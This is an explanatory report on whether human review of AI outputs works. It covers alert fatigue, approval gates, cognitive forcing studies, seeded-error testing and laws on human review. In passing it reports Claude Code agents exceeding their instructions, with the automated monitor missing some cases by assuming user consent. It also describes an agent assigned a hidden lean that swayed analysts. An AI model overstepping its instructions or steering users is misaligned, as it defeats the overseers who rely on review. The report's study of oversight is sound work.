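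People tend to stop responding to warnings that come too often, which is called alert fatigue. Hospitals have long seen this with software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. Tahmina Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of such software in 2020 and found that doctors dismissed between 46% and 96% of the alerts. This isn't necessarily careless, because doctors should dismiss false alarms. In the same studies, between 29% and 100% of the dismissals were appropriate.

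Most of these alerts came from fixed rules, such as those for drug interactions, so the figures don't predict how often people would dismiss an AI's expressions of doubt. But they show that experts get used to dismissing warnings, and a doctor who has dismissed fifty false alarms may dismiss the next alert without reading it.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making a flag stricter, but it then misses more errors. If the flag above kept the same d′ but marked only 1% of right outputs instead of 10%, it would catch about 42% of wrong ones. In 1,000 outputs with ten errors, it would raise ten false alarms instead of 99, but catch about four errors instead of eight. Where an error could kill someone, an organisation may reasonably prefer the extra false alarms, provided it gives its reviewers time to investigate them.

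### When there is no warning

An output without a flag is less likely to be wrong, so some reassurance is reasonable. In the example where 5% of all outputs are wrong, 1.2% of the unflagged ones are. But that figure assumes the flag catches 80% of errors, and it may catch far fewer of the mistakes that several models share.

Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. One likely reason is that models learn from much of the same text.

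Suppose two models are each wrong 5% of the time and a flag appears whenever they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on two or three questions in a thousand, and an answer they agree on has at most a 0.3% chance of being wrong. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, that chance rises to about 2.6%. A reviewer who wrongly assumed the mistakes were independent would underestimate the risk roughly ninefold.

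Asking the same model again is even weaker protection when the question calls for judgment. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial, the agent made the same choices 91% of the time when it had no assigned lean, so comparing its runs would rarely have revealed that another option was defensible.

People may trust an answer more than they should if they take a missing flag to mean that the answer has been checked. An interface could reduce this risk by showing what the software compared the answer with. For the woman with the boots, "No conflict found with the returns policy dated March 2025" would be more useful than a green tick, because she could see that the policy was out of date.

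The effect of such a notice in everyday use is harder to predict. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that experiments isolate the effect of particular cues, while people in real conversations see a mixture of them. An expression of doubt may do little if it follows three fluent paragraphs and a dozen citations.

### Showing both sides

Software can also show people the conflicting answers themselves. In a 2024 experiment by Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues, 252 people read one or more AI-written passages answering the same question. Inconsistencies between the passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability and improved their understanding of the information. The benefit was clearer with two passages than with three.

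Also in 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true. People who read a model's explanations were about as accurate as people who used a search engine, and faster, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. Showing people arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but they still did no better than those who used the search engine.

Recchia and colleagues also found little benefit in a preliminary experiment with arguments for both answers. A likely reason is that a model can argue well for a false answer too. Someone who can't judge the arguments may become less sure without becoming more accurate, and may even abandon a correct answer.

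The case for showing both sides is stronger when both options are defensible, as they were for the analysts in the Anthropic trial, because nobody has to work out which argument is false.

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, already listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the new version models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about, and should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

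The new version also says that when a user may be about to make a mistake, the model should raise relevant information and overlooked consequences without "substituting its own judgment" for the user's (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz approves of much of the document but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in hard cases. One such case is deciding how strongly to argue for one of two defensible options.

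Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has similar aims. Under it, Claude should admit when it is unsure or doesn't know, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking.

These documents describe what the companies want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet its specification. Even a perfectly honest model could not warn people about a mistake it had no doubts about. Honesty about doubt also wouldn't have been enough for the analysts, because most of them followed the agent's honest case for its assigned option.

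An agent could instead argue for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Asking first would show the user when she was changing her mind. But it may not protect her judgment, since analysts who stated a preference before the agent did still switched 60% of the time when it disagreed. Once the user has stated her view, the agent might also just agree with it, leaving her no better informed. Researchers could test both ideas by repeating the trial with an agent that argues for both options in one group and asks first in another, and measuring how much its 72-point influence falls.

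## Do approval steps make people check?

An approval step ensures that someone acts before an output goes further, but that person may not check it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission, and in one test most people let through a plainly dangerous command. Having people answer before they see the AI's answer reduced overreliance in an influential 2021 experiment, but similar methods have failed in several later ones, including a 2026 study of doctors. The case for asking people to approve only a few risky outputs is stronger, though it depends on knowing which outputs are risky.

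An approval gate is a step at which an output goes no further until a person approves it. The simplest gate is a button marked "Approve". Other designs try to make the person think, or change who approves what. To override an error, a reviewer has to notice it, judge it on independent grounds, act in time and have the decision stand. Each design helps with only some of this:

| Design | What it supports | How it fails |
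|---|---|---|
| Confirmation click | Acting in time, because the output waits | People click without reading |
| Answering first | Judging on independent grounds | People drop their own answer when the AI disagrees, or have none to give |
| Written reason | Noticing the error, if finding a reason means looking at the evidence | People repeat the AI's reason, or approve to avoid writing one |
| Enforced delay | Noticing the error | People wait without looking, and the delays use up the day |
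| Second reviewer | Judging on independent grounds, and having the decision stand | Each reviewer relies on the other |
| Gate for high-risk outputs only | Acting in time, because each output gets more of it | Errors in outputs rated low-risk reach nobody |

Most of these designs do nothing about pressure from managers, such as the payment reviewers faced.

### Answering before the AI does

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap for each meal. It was wrong on a quarter of the meals because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so a careful person could notice the mistake.

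In some versions of the task, people saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the recommendation. All three are cognitive forcing methods. This is how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong:

| | No AI | Recommendation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
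| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

On this measure, forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse than those without AI. On the complete answer, which included the replacement, people followed the AI's mistake 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). These figures imply that forcing lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points on the meals where the AI was right. Some of the benefit therefore came from relying on the AI less in general. The experiment also found no reliable difference between the three methods, so it isn't evidence for answering first in particular.

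*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 13 November 2026) found no benefit for doctors. In the study, 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and answered first, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

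Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so accuracy there equals the share of wrong outputs that the physicians overrode. Those who answered first overrode 52%, and the others overrode 65%. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 27 points worse for answering first to two points better. The groups hardly differed over all four blocks. The study therefore provides no evidence that answering first helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

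The physicians' first answers when classifying the sounds did not become reliably less accurate as the AI got worse, but the physicians gave up some right answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians questioned their own judgment instead of the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly whether anything had changed.

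More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and few real systems would fail this completely. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, which may have confused participants. But participants based their first answers on the same mismatched material, and those answers did not get worse.

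In both studies, people with a wrong AI did worse than people without one. The studies may differ on forcing because the AI's errors differed. Someone who looked at the plate could see the food the AI had overlooked, but a physician who hears a murmur that a supposedly 96% accurate AI has missed can only listen again. Answering first gives a reviewer a judgment of her own, but no new evidence for it. If the woman with the boots had guessed "about a month" before asking her AI assistant, she might well have dropped the guess when it told her sixty days. Checking her receipt would have protected her much better than guessing first.

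Other experiments have mostly been disappointing too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested three forcing methods in an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, and none reduced the bias from AI recommendations. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) found that writing a response before seeing the AI's did not protect people from facts the AI had invented. They also relied on the AI more when they did not have to write first, perhaps to make up for the extra effort. If so, forcing people to think about some outputs could make them check the rest less carefully.

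The benefit of having people choose first may disappear if the AI then argues against their choice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people made a choice and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed its wrong recommendations about as often as people who got an ordinary explanation, possibly because a direct rebuttal is persuasive.

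*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports more encouraging results from experiments with 264 and 210 people. Showing only part of the AI's explanation reduced overreliance when people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Anyone can check a path by adding up the distances, so this fits the idea that cognitive forcing works best when people can check the answer themselves.

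### Reasons, delays and reminders

Requiring reviewers to give a reason could make them look for evidence. But if only rejections need a reason, approving is easier, as it may have been for the workers in Beck and colleagues' study who had to type in corrections. Requiring a reason for every decision removes that imbalance, but reviewers can still repeat the AI's reason, as most of the analysts in the Anthropic trial did.

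In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted a plausible error in three of the tasks. Before judging the draft, some people answered set questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both kinds and some neither.

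People who considered the assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, but their advantage was clear only over the "what if" group, not over people who had no questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with lower odds of a correct judgment than no questions. The paper recommends these questions for reducing overreliance, but its results don't show that they work better than asking no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although that group accepted the most errors.

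A delay helps only if people use it to think. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the 30-second delay came before the recommendation, so people could form their own view while they waited. A timer that locks the "Approve" button starts after the reviewer has seen the AI's answer, and she can read her email until it ends. A 30-second delay on each of 400 outputs a day also adds up to three hours and 20 minutes.

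An AI can also withhold its answer altogether. In the Behavioural Insights Team's trial, an assistant instructed to encourage reflection and not to give answers mostly helped less than one that gave direct advice. In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room when a better room became available for free. Without AI, those who had paid a large fee were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel than those who had paid a small deposit. Direct advice cut this gap to 16 points, while the reflective assistant did not reliably reduce it. Direct advice also did better at stopping people from judging a decision by its outcome. The reflective assistant stood out only on a moral dilemma, where it made some people's judgments more consistent.

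The trial did not test wrong answers, where a reflective assistant should have an advantage because it gives no answer for people to copy. Direct advice made the bias worse once, when the assistant gave incoherent advice on a choice of magazine subscriptions. Only 65% of people with the reflective assistant finished the survey attentively, compared with 70% of those who got direct advice and 94% of those without AI, so the groups may no longer have been alike by the end.

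Reminding people that an AI can be wrong takes almost no effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such reminders in three experiments with 616 people. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. Most of them first did this with an AI that made systematic mistakes, and then everyone worked alone.

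People were less likely to follow the AI's mistakes when they read that it was wrong 20% of the time than when they read that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about AI errors and biases also made people less likely to carry the AI's bias into the decisions they made alone. But in the third experiment, people who had the AI still made more errors than people who had worked without it from the start.

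Anyone who looked at the image could see these mistakes. A reminder would probably help less with mistakes people can't see, because it doesn't tell them which outputs are wrong. People saw only 60 images with the AI, so the experiments can't show whether a reminder still works after months of use.

### A second reviewer

Two reviewers help most if they judge separately. Suppose each catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of right outputs, as reviewer A did in the earlier example. If their mistakes are independent and either can reject an output, together they catch 84% of errors and wrongly reject 19% of right outputs. If the second reviewer sees that the first has approved and just agrees, the pair still catches only 60%. In practice, two people who read the same fluent answer will probably miss some of the same errors, so 84% is optimistic. Hiding the AI's answer from one of them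 until she has judged the case would make their judgments more independent.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest a second review for consequential actions. They also want organisations to keep reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an approval. A reviewer from another team may find it easier to insist on a rejection. (The law sometimes requires two reviewers, as the next section explains.)

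### Too many outputs to check

Even a well-designed approval step fails if reviewers have no time to check. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months using software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. They reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to read one. Cigna disputed the reporting. The software was much simpler than a language model, but it had the same kind of approval step, with a doctor required to sign off on each denial.

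A reviewer who handles 400 outputs in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each. Lijo's model of checking gives a rough estimate of how many errors she would find. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, she would find about 21% of errors with 72-second checks and about 0.4% with 1.2-second checks. If she checked only 40 outputs, she would have 12 minutes for each and would find about 91% of the errors in them. She would therefore catch more errors by checking those 40 than by checking all 400 if the 40 contained more than about 23% of all the errors.

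This is a good argument for reserving gates for high-risk outputs, but it depends on how those outputs are selected. Outputs that would do serious harm if wrong, such as a large payment or an irreversible deletion, are often easier to identify than outputs that are wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action as AI agents take on longer and more complex tasks, and recommends matching human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

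It also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, which makes sense only if people checked the work they approved.

### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's agent Claude Code originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the 97% alone doesn't show that users are careless. The contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to a stream of small requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

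A better test is to plant an error and see whether people catch it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which another AI model decides whether to allow each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

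This is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The 13.6% may be lower than it would be in real work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were low throughout, but people who get through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

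The automated check screens high-risk actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the second model. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. An early version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

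This kind of gate may not work as well for summaries and diagnoses, because a false sentence in a summary may not stand out the way a command that deletes a database does.

People can also let an agent work and interrupt it when something seems wrong. Blockchain News reports that in an Anthropic study published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they interrupt more during complex tasks.

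Watching and interrupting may be a better use of attention than approving every step. However, people who approve each action have less need to interrupt, and the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that some users may simply have changed a default setting they didn't like.

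### Checks that miss the error

People can also check an agent's work and still approve a mistake. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. They could not move on until the code passed an automatic check, which they knew covered only basic functionality. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the check did not detect.

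Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They usually didn't suspect the defects they missed, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had done some checking of their own:

| How far participants got | Attempts, of 71 |
|---|---|
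| Did some check beyond the automatic one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted check, for a total of 28. An approval step can make people run a test, but they still have to think of one that would reveal the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the bill. Running the supplied example again could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

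Seeing an obvious failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the automatic check had failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the apparent drop needs a larger test.

Careless approvals could also make future outputs harder to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve. They present this as a possible feedback loop and do not measure it.

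They recommend that agents finish a logical unit of work before asking for review, and offer alternatives at risky steps instead of a single recommendation. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives some support to reviewing larger units. But the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* reviewed complete pieces of work and still missed more than half of the hidden defects.

### Testing a gate with seeded errors

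An organisation can test its own approval step with seeded errors, but it has to make sure they do no damage. Anthropic's test was safe because it changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command shown did not run it.

Small tests prove little. If the true catch rate is the same for every seeded error, the 95% intervals are:

| Seeded errors caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate |
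|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 240 of 400 | 55% to 65% |

A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 errors planted as a test may miss anywhere from a fifth to nearly two thirds of errors overall. An organisation comparing two approval steps needs about 150 planted errors for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that catches 60% of errors and one that catches 75%.

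If one output in a hundred contains a planted error, a reviewer has to check 15,000 outputs to encounter 150 planted errors, which takes nearly 38 working days at 400 outputs a day. Pooling results from several reviewers is faster, but it can hide large differences between them. Planting errors more often is also faster, but people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the approval step would look more effective than it is.

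The test should also count how many correct outputs the reviewers reject, since reviewers who know about the seeded errors may simply become stricter. If reviewers miss an error, the organisation can check whether they opened the source and whether they approved the output despite having doubts. If they reject an output that contains a seeded error, someone should check whether the rejection stood.

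Seeded errors may be easier to spot than an AI's real ones. To check this, an expert with plenty of time can re-examine a random sample of approved outputs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

A high catch rate doesn't show that the approval step improves results. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for success. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the person alone. To apply these standards, an organisation has to measure the accuracy of the AI and of its reviewers separately. In the heart-sound study, physicians using the AI did not do better than the AI alone while it was reliable, and they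 did worse than physicians alone once it was unreliable.

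## What does the law require of human review?

Most laws on human review require a competent person with the power to change an AI's output. None of the main ones sets a minimum share of errors that this person must catch. Several let a company avoid stricter rules by involving a human, which gives it a reason to present a weak review as a real one. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias, but its oversight rules will not apply until December 2027.

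### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide who gets public benefits, as well as AI in some products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about returning boots is not high-risk.

Article 14 requires the companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do. They correspond fairly well to the conditions for a meaningful override:

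| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it supports |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Noticing the error |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Noticing the error |
| Interpret the output correctly | Judging the error |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Acting on the judgment |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Acting in time |

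Nothing on the list explicitly gives an overseer independent grounds for judging an AI's output, such as the original document behind a summary. She could interpret the summary perfectly and still miss what it omits. All five items also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of the five protections. The doctors in Pakistan were still susceptible to ChatGPT's errors after 20 hours of AI training. The power to override is more useful, but only to someone who has noticed a problem.

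Article 14 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who just agrees with the first adds nothing. But the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas could deprive someone of their liberty.

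The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* quotes the same wording from the amended Act. Safahi's payment reviewers lacked this authority in practice. "Support" could include enough time to review each output, but the article doesn't mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

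Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If the system helps make decisions about people in a listed area, such as hiring or credit, the deployer must tell those people. Deployers must keep the logs the system generates for at least six months. These logs may show that someone approved an output after two seconds, but not whether they read it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Such a chart doesn't show whether the people assigned to oversight are able to do it.

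As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers separated these changes from a larger package to pass them before the old deadline. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

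Under the new dates, a system already in use when the rules take effect for its type is covered only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore use a hiring system launched in mid-2027 for years without Article 14 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently "AI literate", but now they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy.

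A company can't avoid the high-risk rules by putting a person in charge of the final decision. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and the Commission still has to publish guidance on the oversight duties. That guidance could settle whether "effectively overseen" requires a deployer to have evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

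### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies in the EU, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person still has at least the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision.

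Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person plays a real part in the decision, the article doesn't apply, and neither do its rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how much a person's role in a decision has to matter in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and broadly outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

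The court rejected that argument. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and the calculation was fully automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing it was itself an automated decision. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes the test as whether clients give the score a "determining role". The German court still had to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

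The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal were the only step that counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells AI rankings of job applicants. If employers almost never interview anyone ranked below 50, the company may itself be making automated decisions, even though a recruiter signs every rejection. The court didn't specify how much reliance is required. Reliance in "almost all cases" was enough, but a court could reasonably rule either way if recruiters departed from the ranking a fifth of the time.

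The case involved two organisations, one producing the score and another acting on it. Where a single organisation does both, the question is whether its reviewer has a real part in the decision. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities stated that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that this review was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

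Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that under a European Commission proposal it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appears to have dropped this change. The Council announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions still had to wait for the European Parliament's position. Until the institutions agree on a new law, the existing Article 22 applies.

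### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under those rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful in particular situations.

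The Act defines human involvement more clearly, but it also permits solely automated decisions in more cases. Organisations can now use them for significant decisions on most legal grounds, and the old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it, and have a human intervene. For many decisions, the main protection is therefore a human review that happens only if the person asks for it.

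The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained what makes a review meaningful in guidance on AI that predates the Act. Reviewers should weigh the AI's recommendation instead of applying it routinely, consider all available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the decisions may count as solely automated.

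The second half of that test is essential because a careful reviewer will also agree with an accurate AI most of the time. A high agreement rate is a good reason to investigate a review process, but it is not enough to show that the process is inadequate.

The ICO has also suggested "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading cases to see whether they disagree with the AI. This form of seeded error tests reviewers' behaviour rather than their formal authority.

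### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulator has written the most precise definition of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

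- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. They will then have to notify people beforehand, explain how the technology works if asked, and in many cases let people opt out. A business can avoid offering some opt-outs if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

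Requiring "other information" is a strength because it makes reviewers use independent grounds for their decision, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not require. A recruiter who approves an AI's shortlist without opening any applications would clearly fail the test.

But a recruiter who reads the applications and then follows the AI anyway would probably pass. So would most of the analysts in the Anthropic trial, who had the data and were free to choose differently but usually adopted the agent's randomly assigned preference. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which would have brought them closer to the SCHUFA ruling, but the regulator removed that part in 2025. Under the final rules, the test is whether the person did the review, not how strongly the AI influenced it.

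### Software that advises doctors

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the software is intended to let them independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation when diagnosing or treating a patient.

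The FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. To meet the condition, a developer should explain in plain language what the software is for, which patient data it needs, how its logic works and what evidence supports it. The software should also point out relevant gaps, such as missing data about the patient. Software for urgent decisions generally doesn't qualify, since a clinician has no time to review the basis of its advice. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify either, so an AI that rates mammograms remains a device no matter how well its developer explains it. The exemption also doesn't cover advice to patients.

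The previous version, from 2022, cited automation bias as a reason for caution about software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible when there is only one good option, because a longer list would just add bad ones. But if the software has overlooked an alternative, a clinician who sees a single recommendation is less likely to discover it.

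The condition depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not on how often they do it. For a chatbot, that assumes a lot about how clinicians will behave. The doctors in Pakistan could check its recommendations against other medical resources, but these did not fully protect them. Explaining the basis of a recommendation is clearly better than hiding it, but it doesn't mean anyone will check.

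### Insurance denials

Some American states go further and reserve a particular decision for a clinician. In California, a health insurer may use AI to review treatment requests, but since January 2025 the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can do that. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

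Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Nebraska prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Nebraska's rule is the weakest of the three safeguards against automation bias, because a doctor who glances at the file and agrees with the AI can claim that their own judgment was a second basis.

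Cigna's doctors reportedly signed off on denials in about a second each, so a rule that only required a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. California's rule requires the doctor to consider the patient's history, which nobody can do in a second. But neither California nor Arizona sets a minimum review time, so a regulator would have to prove from the records that a review was too quick to be genuine.

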